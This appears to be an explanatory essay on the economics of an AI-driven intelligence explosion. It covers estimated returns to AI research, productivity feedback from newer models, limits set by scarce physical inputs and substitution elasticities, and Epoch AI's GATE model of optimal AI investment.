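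Capability reaches infinity in finite time only if the lengths of the rounds have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite one. Rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on become arbitrarily short, but their total length grows without limit, so capability never reaches infinity, however large the gain in each round. If round n instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, all the rounds together take about 100 years, and capability reaches infinity by then even if the gain in round n is only 1/n.

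In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a process that meets both conditions. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Since the researchers run on those computers, they now work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. Now suppose each doubling takes at least three months because new chips can't be built any faster. Computers are then 16 times faster after three years and nine months, and 512 times faster after five years. Speed keeps increasing 16-fold each year, which is exponential growth, so it never becomes infinite.

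An AI agent can already rewrite, in seconds, the program that manages its work, and then rewrite it again. Ord expects this kind of improvement to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Training a better model takes much longer and probably requires some minimum amount of time, so he expects growth to speed up, settle into a fast exponential and finally level off.

Ord's objection applies directly to the six-year result of Davidson and colleagues. The date at which their model reaches infinity comes from equations in which improvements feed back instantly, so it is better read as the latest time by which something outside the model must have slowed growth. It gives little indication of how far AI would have progressed by then. In Ord's example of growth that never reaches infinity, a measure of intelligence grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the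 third. If the pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in a year.

The generation time also affects how much a company gains from buying more chips. In Burtsev's model, when r is above one, the extra progress from an improvement can grow by at most a factor of r per development cycle, however much research is done. With r = 1.33 and a six-month cycle, it can double no faster than about every 14 months. A company near this limit would gain little from more chips unless they also shortened the cycle. Halving the cycle to three months would allow a doubling every seven months. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report how long their cycles take, especially for training new models.

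## Measured returns to AI research

AI research can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if r, the returns to research, is above one. Most central estimates of r for software lie between 0.8 and 2, with wide margins of error. AI still does only part of the research, so economists also want to know how much each new model adds to it.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

To estimate r, economists divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers doubles, r is ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6.

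Dividing software growth by the growth of research effort gives r exactly only when software grows at a steady rate. Suppose λ = 0.8 and β = 1 in Jones's equation, so the true r is 0.8. Research effort has long grown by 50% a year and software by 40% (continuously compounded). A hiring boom then raises the growth of effort to 100% a year. Software growth takes years to catch up, so dividing the new rates gives 0.4 at first and 0.67 two years later. If software growth is slowing, the ratio is too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the method reasonable for the past, when algorithms improved at a fairly steady pace, but don't expect it to hold once AI changes that pace.

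Research effort is also hard to measure, because it combines people, chips for experiments and chips that run AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending. This works if companies minimize costs, because each input's share then equals its elasticity. AI companies don't publish the shares, so most estimates count only people, often indirectly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used the number of different authors who had published papers in a field. If researchers in neighbouring fields also contributed, and their number grew at a different rate, the resulting r is wrong.

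### Estimates for software

In 2020, the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that progress at a constant rate takes more and more research in fields as different as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. This means β is above zero, but r is still above one if β is smaller than λ.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied the same approach to AI in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They compared progress in several areas of software with growth in the number of researchers and concluded that software had probably grown faster. Tadepalli gives their range for r as 1 to 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind were more cautious in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They judged from earlier estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues that returns could be high enough for hyperbolic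 growth, but found the evidence inconclusive. One of those estimates is for computer chess. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports that few other kinds of software have frequent measurements of progress.

Tadepalli also lists estimates by Ho and Whitfill, and by Davidson and Thomas Houlden.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
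| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Several areas of software | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the last range lies entirely above one, and it may be too high. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. Chan and colleagues also name errors that would make the estimates too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after the main training run, such as better use of tools. The estimates for AI also measure how efficiently companies train models, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it runs them.

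Chan and colleagues calculate from Ho and Whitfill's estimates that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back. They average the estimates to λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, but a λ above one means that researchers working at the same time help each other more than they duplicate work. If we lower λ to one and keep r the same, the tenfold acceleration takes almost two years. At λ = 0.8, it takes nearly two and a half.

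### How much research an extra point of capability must add

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback loop for the period when people still do much of the research. They multiply three elasticities. The first is r, the second is the percentage increase in research effort when AI capability rises by 1%, and the third is the percentage increase in capability when algorithms become 1% more efficient. Acceleration can sustain itself if the product is above one.

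*Investing in Intelligence* measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, and treats each one-point increase in the index as a one-unit increase in the logarithm of capability.

1. Algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled every year, so r is ln 3/ln 3, or one.
2. Across existing models, doubling the computing power for training adds about 4.5 points to the index. This corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power.
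3. The remaining elasticity must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. An extra point has to increase research effort by at least 15%.

At the 15% threshold, a one-point gain in capability increases research effort by 15%, which eventually makes algorithms 15% more efficient and adds another point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

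The actual speed-up seems to be lower than 15% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, while 15% per point would have produced a more than ninefold increase.

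Even 9% would be strong feedback. The loop would have a strength of 0.56, so if computing power for training stayed fixed, software would eventually grow about 2.3 times as fast as it would from the other research inputs alone.

### Why both percentages are uncertain

The 15% threshold depends on how fast algorithms have improved. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. If research effort triples every year and the other assumptions stay the same, the threshold changes as follows.

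| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | r | Extra research needed per point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 times | Initial training, small models | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | Initial training, the largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | Initial training, the value they use | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of development | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages of development | 2.10 | 7% |

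With the highest estimate, 9% is already enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

The 9% figure is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their speed-up. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2–4% per point. The calculation also mixes two models, since the fourfold gain came from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points came from another model.

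Even if the estimate of a fourfold speed-up in people's work is correct, research effort would rise less than fourfold, because research also needs experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models. If people contribute a third of research effort, making them four times as productive raises total research effort by only 59%, or 3% per point.

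But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points added 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Their formulas also allow a check that doesn't rely on surveys. Studies of how companies can trade computing power for training against computing power for running models suggest that one extra point is equivalent to having 16–35% more AI researchers. The effect on total research effort depends on the share of research spending that goes to running those AI researchers. Even at 35%, an extra point reaches the 15% threshold only if this share is at least about half. The underlying data are from 2023, and nobody outside the companies knows the share, but half would be a lot for companies that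 also pay for staff and large experiments.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

The calculation treats capability as a single number, but the feedback loop requires only the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms, not the broad ones that raise economic output.

For broad capabilities to accelerate too, better algorithms have to keep improving them. Suppose that, after all feedback, a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency increases the flow of new improvements by 1.2%. Algorithms then accelerate, because 1.2 is greater than one. But if the effect of algorithms on broad capabilities weakens by 0.3% with each 1% rise in efficiency, the corresponding number for broad capabilities is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so their growth slows while algorithms keep accelerating.

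This could happen because an AI agent can quickly test whether a change to a training program helps. Chan and colleagues point out that in biology, AI may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that near-term acceleration is more likely to be confined to easily checked work, including programming and much of mathematics, than to be broad. But they allow that gains could spread, since a system that optimizes benchmarks might discover how to learn efficiently from few examples and then improve at everything else.

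Acceleration can also be limited to some algorithms. If the code that runs on the chips already achieves half of its possible efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency, however good it becomes at writing code.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

For Tadepalli, an intelligence explosion requires progress in both capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks with the same chips. All the tasks have to get done, so if only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people eventually limit research. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI work has to cover more and more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own returns to research, and both returns must therefore be above one.

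Efficiency returns are simpler to calculate. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows by 0.92 a year and research staff by 0.86 (continuously compounded rates, where 0.69 means doubling). The ratio of efficiency growth to staff growth is 1.07.

He measures capability by METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of this growth to software. He uses the tasks that METR had people complete to estimate how working time divides between short and long tasks, and infers that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still requires humans. Software progress alone then reduces the human share of the work to slightly less than a third of its previous level each year.

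Since the tasks complement each other, reducing the human share can raise research output a lot. In the baseline, halving that share raises the limit on research almost sixfold if AI work is plentiful. The limit grows 3.45 times as fast as research staff, a ratio called the capability return.

Tadepalli then varied all the inputs within their ranges in 200,000 simulations.

| | Baseline | Median | 95% interval | Share of simulations above one |
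| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

An intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, so it is not the probability of an explosion.

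The capability returns look well above one, but they depend on few observations. Only 15 tasks in the sample took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5, so the model extrapolates to research projects that last for months. If Tadepalli includes all tasks longer than one hour, each doubling of the horizon automates about 30% of the remaining work, and capability returns fall to 1.4. They fall by about the same amount if AI work cannot replace human work across tasks at all. With both changes, they fall to about 0.5.

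Efficiency returns matter more for the result because they start close to one, and they are the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. Tadepalli combines four measures of efficiency growth. Dividing each by the growth in staff gives very different returns.

| Measure of efficiency growth | Weight | Growth per year | Efficiency returns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score, after removing hardware gains | 1/2 | 1.17 | 1.36 |
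| Computing power to train language models | 1/6 | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Computing power to train image classifiers | 1/6 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that don't depend on the size of the model | 1/6 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion never happens in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grows most slowly, but it happens in 85% of simulations in the fastest fifth.

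### Why the two papers differ

The two papers report nearly the same returns, 1.00 in one and 1.07 in the other, but they differ on what capability adds. Cunningham and colleagues find that better models don't yet add enough to research, while Tadepalli finds that capability is probably improving fast enough.

Part of the reason is that they answer different questions. Cunningham and colleagues calculate whether the feedback is strong enough now. Tadepalli's conditions describe what eventually happens if past trends continue and the human share keeps shrinking. Early in that process, each newly automated task takes chips away from others, so growth may not accelerate yet even if both returns are above one. Feedback that is too weak today can therefore still be on course to cross the threshold.

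They also use different evidence. Tadepalli counts a task as automated once a model can do it under test conditions, while productivity surveys also reflect how long people take to check the result and whether they use AI. Cunningham and colleagues include experiments in research effort, but Tadepalli leaves them out of his main calculation. If he counted computing power for experiments as two-thirds of research spending, research effort would grow by 1.15 a year instead of 0.86, and efficiency returns would fall from 1.07 to 0.80.

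### What experiments could settle

More data on past growth may not help much, because staff, chips and software all grew together. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to separate the effects of labour and computing power by using changes in their relative price. If companies can easily replace one with the other, they should use more of whichever becomes cheaper.

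Tadepalli reports two incompatible estimates of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power. When all research computing is counted, the elasticity is 2.58, so researchers can easily replace chips. When research computing is measured by the number of full-size experiments it can run, the elasticity is −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but with a standard error of 0.18 the estimate is consistent with zero, which would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all. If labour and computing power start out equally important and the number of AI researchers rises a hundredfold while the supply of chips stays fixed, research effort would increase about 35-fold with an elasticity of 2.58 and not at all with an elasticity of zero.

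The size of training runs raises a similar problem for measures of software progress. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older models with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to larger models. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more at larger scale, such as the transformer architecture behind today's language models, contributed a factor of 2,700. Only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale, and the lowest value in Tadepalli's table is based on this figure. If new algorithms help only in larger training runs, past gains overstate what AI researchers could achieve on a fixed number of chips.

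Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation, that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because companies kept building larger models and rewarded such discoveries. If the number of chips were fixed, AI researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do. Past data can't show how many such algorithms they would find.

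Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment in which companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive with people, so companies could vary the number of AI agents instead. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

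METR ran a small experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human work costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain. The agents found their first improvements for less, but progress nearly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. This suggests that the agents quickly used up the ideas they could find, although the data on progress against spending come from a single run.

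### Has AI doubled the pace of progress?

AI companies' published figures show that their use of AI is growing rapidly, but they don't directly measure the pace of progress. According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

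If λ = 0.8, doubling the pace of progress takes about 2.4 times as much research effort. If people contribute a third of that effort, the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported would raise the pace by only about 45%.

Keeping progress at twice its old pace would be harder still. Suppose β = 1, other research effort grows by 100% a year, and AI doubles the pace once, then stops improving. Because faster progress uses up ideas sooner, the pace would be only 29% above its old level after a year and 11% after two. To sustain a doubling, AI would have to keep increasing the growth of research effort.

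Chan and colleagues, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published a paper in September 2026 that describes AI progress over the last few years as rapid but largely steady. They believe productivity gains from AI have not reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. These are the researchers' own views, not an official statement by either company.

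AI companies could answer the question better with data they already have. Anthropic has divided its research and development work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. It published only the totals, so Tadepalli had to infer the automated share from the length of METR's tasks.

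## How scarce inputs lower the return to intelligence

Even if AI research keeps accelerating, extra intelligence is worth only what it helps produce, and most things people want also take machines, materials, energy or physical labor to produce. If these other inputs don't grow, each addition to intelligence is worth less than the one before.

### An example with one unit of physical input

Take an economy with one unit of physical input, which stands for machines, buildings and manual work. With I units of intelligence, it produces

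Y = 2I/(1 + I)

a year. However much intelligence people add, output stays below 2. The marginal return is

dY/dI = 2/(1 + I)²

Suppose a unit of intelligence costs one unit of output and never wears out, and investors require 8% a year. The first small amount returns 200% a year, but investors stop at I = 4 because the marginal return there is only 2/25, or 8%. Output is then 1.6.

If intelligence becomes 100 times cheaper, the return on buying a little more of it rises to 800%. Investors therefore buy more until I = 49, which takes only 0.45 of spending and brings the return back to 8%. Output is then only 1.96. The whole stock of intelligence now costs 0.49 to replace, compared with 4 before. A fall in the price of intelligence alone therefore doesn't sustain high returns, and here it even reduces the wealth people hold in intelligence.

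The example has an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.5. This means that if intelligence becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical input, firms use about 0.5% more of it per unit of physical input. For other values of σ, the formula becomes

Y = [½ + ½·I^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

and the same fall in cost has very different effects.

| σ | Output if intelligence costs 1 | Output if it costs 0.01 | Upper limit on output |
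| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.26 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.56 | 5.83 | 8 |
| 1 | 6.25 | 625 | None |

If σ is 2, the marginal return never falls below 25%, so investors who require 8% keep buying intelligence even at its original cost.

When σ is below one, the owners of the scarce input receive most of the gain. In the example, the unit of physical input earns 1.28 a year at first and 1.92 once intelligence is cheap, and its share of total income rises from 80% to 98%. Economists call this a Baumol effect. Activities that improve slowly come to dominate costs, so the growth of the whole economy increasingly depends on them. The effect has been weak so far. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, puts its effect on American consumption growth at around −0.1% a year, because slow-improving industries have not gained much share.

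### Work that someone has to do in person

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, build a model of this kind for the whole economy. Their physical sector contains all work that people must do in person, including work that takes a lot of thought, such as surgery and classroom teaching. The intelligence sector contains work that people could do remotely. In the model, AI eventually takes over the intelligence sector completely, and everyone then works in the physical one.

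When Kording and Marinescu set σ between the two sectors to 0.6, output has a ceiling unless the physical sector grows. On their baseline numbers, once AI does all the remote work, unlimited further AI would raise output about 3.2-fold. Nobody has measured σ for these two sectors, so they borrow the value for capital and labour in American manufacturing. They also choose the weight of the physical sector for illustration, and the increase in output ranges from 1.9-fold to 6.9-fold across the weights they try. When they set σ to 1.33, the ceiling disappears.

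Kording and Marinescu's evidence that intelligence saturates is indirect. Among the top 3% of earners, cognitive ability declines slightly as earnings rise, but this pattern among people is weak evidence about machines outside the human range. They also cite Bloom and colleagues' finding that ideas get harder to find, but this could happen without any shortage of physical inputs.

The history of computers is better evidence. Computing was getting cheaper rapidly, but even at its height in the 1990s and 2000s, information technology added at most one percentage point to annual growth. For generative AI, *Investing in Intelligence* cites a late-2024 survey in which Americans reported time savings of 1.4% across all workers. The survey was done before AI agents could do much work on their own, so it is a poor guide to what AI adds now.

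### Weak links

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) divides production into many tasks instead of two sectors. Within a task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is only 0.3, so every task is essential and the scarcest ones limit output. Jones gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

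If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of costs, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

In the example with σ = 0.5, intelligence earns 20% of income when I = 4. Unlimited intelligence would multiply output by 1/0.8, or 1.25, raising it from 1.6 to its limit of 2. Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so with σ at 0.3, infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. With the same σ, if infinitely productive AI did all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth.

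The formula leaves out what happens to the people and machines that AI replaces. If they could all move to the remaining tasks without loss, those tasks would get 50% more inputs, and output would rise by 78% instead. Surgeons and electricians take years to train, so the formula's lower figure is more realistic at first and the 78% figure is more realistic later.

To calibrate the model, Jones and Tonetti study American private business from 1950 to 2023. They find that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs, while the share of automated tasks rose from a third to 81%. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth would not have happened, because better machines would have kept improving tasks that no longer held production back. These results depend heavily on the pace of automation, which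 Jones and Tonetti measured by having ChatGPT's research tool rate lists of tasks. If the true pace was half as fast, the 3.6-point gap shrinks to 0.1.

They then let automation speed up research as well as production, and project two futures. In the first, AI continues the past pattern of private business. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which is 9.5 percentage points faster than people do. Growth starts at 4.2%, approaches 10% by 2040 and, if machines can eventually do every task, becomes infinite shortly before 2060.

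*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each group takes weak links. The pace of automation also matters. The blogger Bayesian Investor, who heard Jones speak, predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), because he expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow. He quotes 13% for their fastest scenario, apparently from a newer draft.

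### What is known about σ

Jones and Tonetti rely on estimates of σ between capital and labour: 0.3 from a review of many studies, and 0.5–0.7 and 0.4–0.5 from two recent papers. They argue that σ between tasks must be lower than these figures, because firms can also respond to cheaper machines by automating more tasks, which makes capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other. Nordhaus, however, judges that the elasticity for the whole economy can't be reliably distinguished from one, and that the elasticity between information capital and other inputs may be above one. In the table above, the gain is 6% at an elasticity of 0.3 and a hundredfold at an elasticity of one.

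Income shares are another check. When an input gets cheaper and σ is below one, its share of income should fall, as intelligence's share falls from 20% to 2% in the example. Computers followed this pattern, with their share of American business income dropping from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though chips now have some 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s.

*Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of income going to software capital, defined to include software and AI research, has risen sharply since 2017. Most of the rise is in the industries that produce software. Some of the rise in other industries may be hidden, because official statistics treat what firms there pay for cloud services as a running cost rather than a use of capital.

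Software's rising share of income doesn't prove that σ is above one, since the share also rises when software takes over tasks from people. Bontadini and colleagues explain that economy-wide data mix two elasticities, one for replacing people with software within a task and one for replacing one task with another. Only the elasticity between tasks determines how tightly the remaining human work limits output. For example, AI might completely replace human programmers without replacing the electricians who wire data centres.

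### Tests for an approaching singularity

Nordhaus looked for signs that the economy was approaching a singularity, which he defines as growth above 20% a year. In his simulation, labour is constant, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and σ is 1.25. Little seems to happen for decades, but capital slowly comes to dominate production, and growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years.

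He derived six tests from this model. Two were positive: capital's share of income was rising, and information capital was a growing share of all capital. The estimates of σ were ambiguous. Productivity growth had slowed, the ratio of capital to output was not accelerating, and he found no sign that official statistics were missing a boom. When he extrapolated the two positive trends, the singularity was still about a century away.

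The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* uses three of these tests and adds others. It leaves out σ, which is hard to estimate regularly, and the capital–output ratio, which could fall in an explosion as each machine produces more. It compares recent data with a range simulated from earlier data, mostly from 1997 to 2019. It counts a result in the top 5% of that range as strong evidence of a transformation and one in the next 15% as mild evidence. The results for July 2026 were as follows.

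| Evidence | Indicators |
| --- | --- |
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; information equipment's share of all equipment; software's share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, of labour productivity and of total factor productivity; energy use; two measures of capital's share along whole supply chains |

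Six of the 12 indicators are at least mildly positive, whereas chance alone would produce two or three. But the simulations hold each trend flat after 2010, so an indicator that keeps rising at its old pace can count as strong evidence. Both strong indicators kept rising this way. The researchers see no decisive evidence of a transformation.

The supply-chain measures are the most direct evidence on scarce inputs. They track how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to capital and how much to labour, including the labour of all suppliers. If capital received the full dollar for electronics, machines could make more machines without human work. Capital's share in electronics is flat or slightly falling. Output growth is also near its historical average, well below the 4.2% at which Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario starts.

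### A permanent ceiling or a delay

Output in the worked example can't exceed 2 because nobody can add to the physical input. Now suppose people can build more of it, at a cost of 16 per unit. Before intelligence got cheaper, physical input earned 1.28/16, or 8%, the same as intelligence. Afterwards it earns 12%, so investors build more and buy the intelligence to go with it. Doubling both inputs doubles output, so the ceiling disappears and the return settles at

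i = 2/(√c + √v)²

where c is the cost of a unit of physical input and v the cost of a unit of intelligence. The last column below applies Ramsey's rule with θ = 2 and ρ = 2%.

| Cost of intelligence | Cost of physical input | Return | Growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 | 8% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 16 | 12% | 5% |
| Free | 16 | 12.5% | 5% |
| 0.01 | 4 | 45% | 22% |

Making intelligence free raises the return by only 4.5 percentage points. If AI also cuts the cost of physical input by three quarters, for example by running factories in which robots build robots, the return rises to 45%.

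Robots have become cheaper much more slowly than AI. Kording and Marinescu cite a fall in the average price of an industrial robot from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, after inflation, so the price halved roughly every 13 years. These figures come from a 2021 publication, so the last few years were forecasts. They put the halving time for the price of a given AI task at about six months. But the price of a robot doesn't show how much it can do. If better AI lets a robot do ten times as much work at the same price, physical work becomes cheaper.

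New goods can also raise the ceiling. In the original example, each unit of output needs at least half a unit of physical input. If AI designs goods that are worth as much but need only a tenth of a unit, the ceiling rises from 2 to 10. In computing, for example, the power needed for a given amount of computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the first electronic computers, by Nordhaus's rough figures. Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed and treat new methods as better ways to do old tasks. They say a version with new goods gave many of the same predictions, but leave a full study to later work.

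σ itself could rise over time. A video call can replace a business trip, for example, and Kording and Marinescu accept that technology may keep turning physical tasks into virtual ones. If σ ended up above one, more intelligence would keep raising output even with a fixed physical sector.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, the share of tasks that machines can eventually do determines whether the remaining human tasks limit growth permanently or only delay an explosion. If people always have to do 5% of the tasks, perfect automation of the other 95% multiplies output by about 3.6. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. A third possibility is that the human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. In that case, growth explodes if machines improve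 as fast as they have in the computer industry, and slowly climbs to 19% a year if they improve as fast as they have in private business.

With the private-business calibration, all of these paths look the same for the next 75 years, so growth figures alone can't show whether there is a ceiling or only a delay. To an investor, a long delay is almost as bad as a ceiling. At a required return of 8%, a payment in 2060 is worth about 7% of the same payment in 2026. A society with a discount rate of 2% would still value well-being in 2060 at about half as much as well-being today, so it has much more reason to care about the difference.

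## Calculated optimal investment in AI

Ramsey's rule gives the saving rate for a given return, but the return on AI depends on how much a society has already invested in it. A model has to include both the saving decision and the technology to find the saving rate and the return together. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, does this. Under its default settings, the optimal investment in AI in 2025 was almost a quarter of world output.

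### Once around the loop

GATE has a single planner, who divides world output each year between consumption and four kinds of investment: chips, research on chips, research on software, and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. The planner maximizes the sum over all future years of

e^(−(ρ−n)t) · (c^(1−θ) − 1)/(1−θ)

where c is consumption per person and n is population growth. This is Ramsey's problem with more things to invest in. The default discount rate is 5% and θ is 1.45. Studies of Americans imply a θ of about 1.7, but people in richer countries seem to mind uneven consumption less, so Epoch AI chose a lower value for a world that is about to become rich.

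Suppose the planner starts by buying chips. Chip factories take about two years to build, so buying many chips at once drives up their cost. Increasing the chip stock by a fraction x in one year costs ((1 + 2x)^4 − 1)/8 times what the whole existing stock would cost at normal prices. For ordinary capital, the corresponding multiple is only x + x²/2.

| Added in a year, as a share of the stock | Cost per dollar's worth of chips | Cost per dollar's worth of ordinary capital |
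| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $1.34 | $1.05 |
| 30% | $2.31 | $1.15 |
| 50% | $3.75 | $1.25 |
| 100% | $10.00 | $1.50 |

Chips also wear out at 30% a year, so just keeping the stock constant costs more than twice the normal price.

Research spending makes chips and software more efficient, following Jones-type equations with a ceiling added. By default, a dollar can eventually buy up to 100,000 times as much computing power as in 2025, and software can become up to 10,000 times as efficient. Software improvements apply to every chip at once, while better chip designs help only the chips bought afterwards.

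The planner then divides effective compute between training and running AI. Training determines which tasks AI can do. Below a threshold C₀, more training automates nothing new. Above it, the automated share of tasks is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) · log(C/C₀)/log(C₁/C₀)

where C is the effective compute used for training, f₀ is the share already automated and C₁ is enough to automate everything. Each tenfold increase in training therefore automates the same number of further tasks. The economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025), in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, give the defaults as 10% for f₀ and 10^36 operations for C₁. If C₀ were 10^30, each tenfold increase would automate another 15% of all tasks. Letting a model compute for longer on a hard task can replace some training, but by default only up to the equivalent of a 316-fold larger training run.

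The remaining computing power runs "digital workers", which do automated tasks alongside people. Output has an elasticity of 0.35 with respect to ordinary capital and 0.65 with respect to the combined work of people and machines. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so the tasks that still need people limit how much output grows from automating the others. Output still rises, and the planner again divides it between consumption and investment. A computer program finds the best plan by gradually adjusting 160 years of these decisions until further changes no longer improve it.

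### A quarter of world output

When Epoch AI launched GATE in March 2025, it reported that the model's planner immediately put 20% of world output into AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. In June, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) put the optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of output. For comparison, GATE assumes actual spending on chips and data centres started at about $200 billion a year.

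In GATE, economic growth exceeds 20% a year once AI can do about 30% of tasks, and 30% a year once it can do 50–70%. With the model's default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho consider this "extremely unlikely" and think the model's near-term path is far too aggressive to be plausible. They recommend GATE for its qualitative lessons.

Under the model's production function, 30% automation can be enough for growth of 20% a year. Suppose AI takes over a share f of tasks, digital workers are unlimited, people move to the remaining tasks, and ordinary capital stays the same. With the default settings, output then rises by a factor of (1/(1 − f))^1.65. This factor is 1.8 at 30% automation, and going from 30% to 40% adds another 29%. Growth of 20% a year therefore requires AI to take over about seven more percentage points of tasks each year. If each tenfold increase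 in effective training compute automates 15% of tasks, that compute only has to triple every year.

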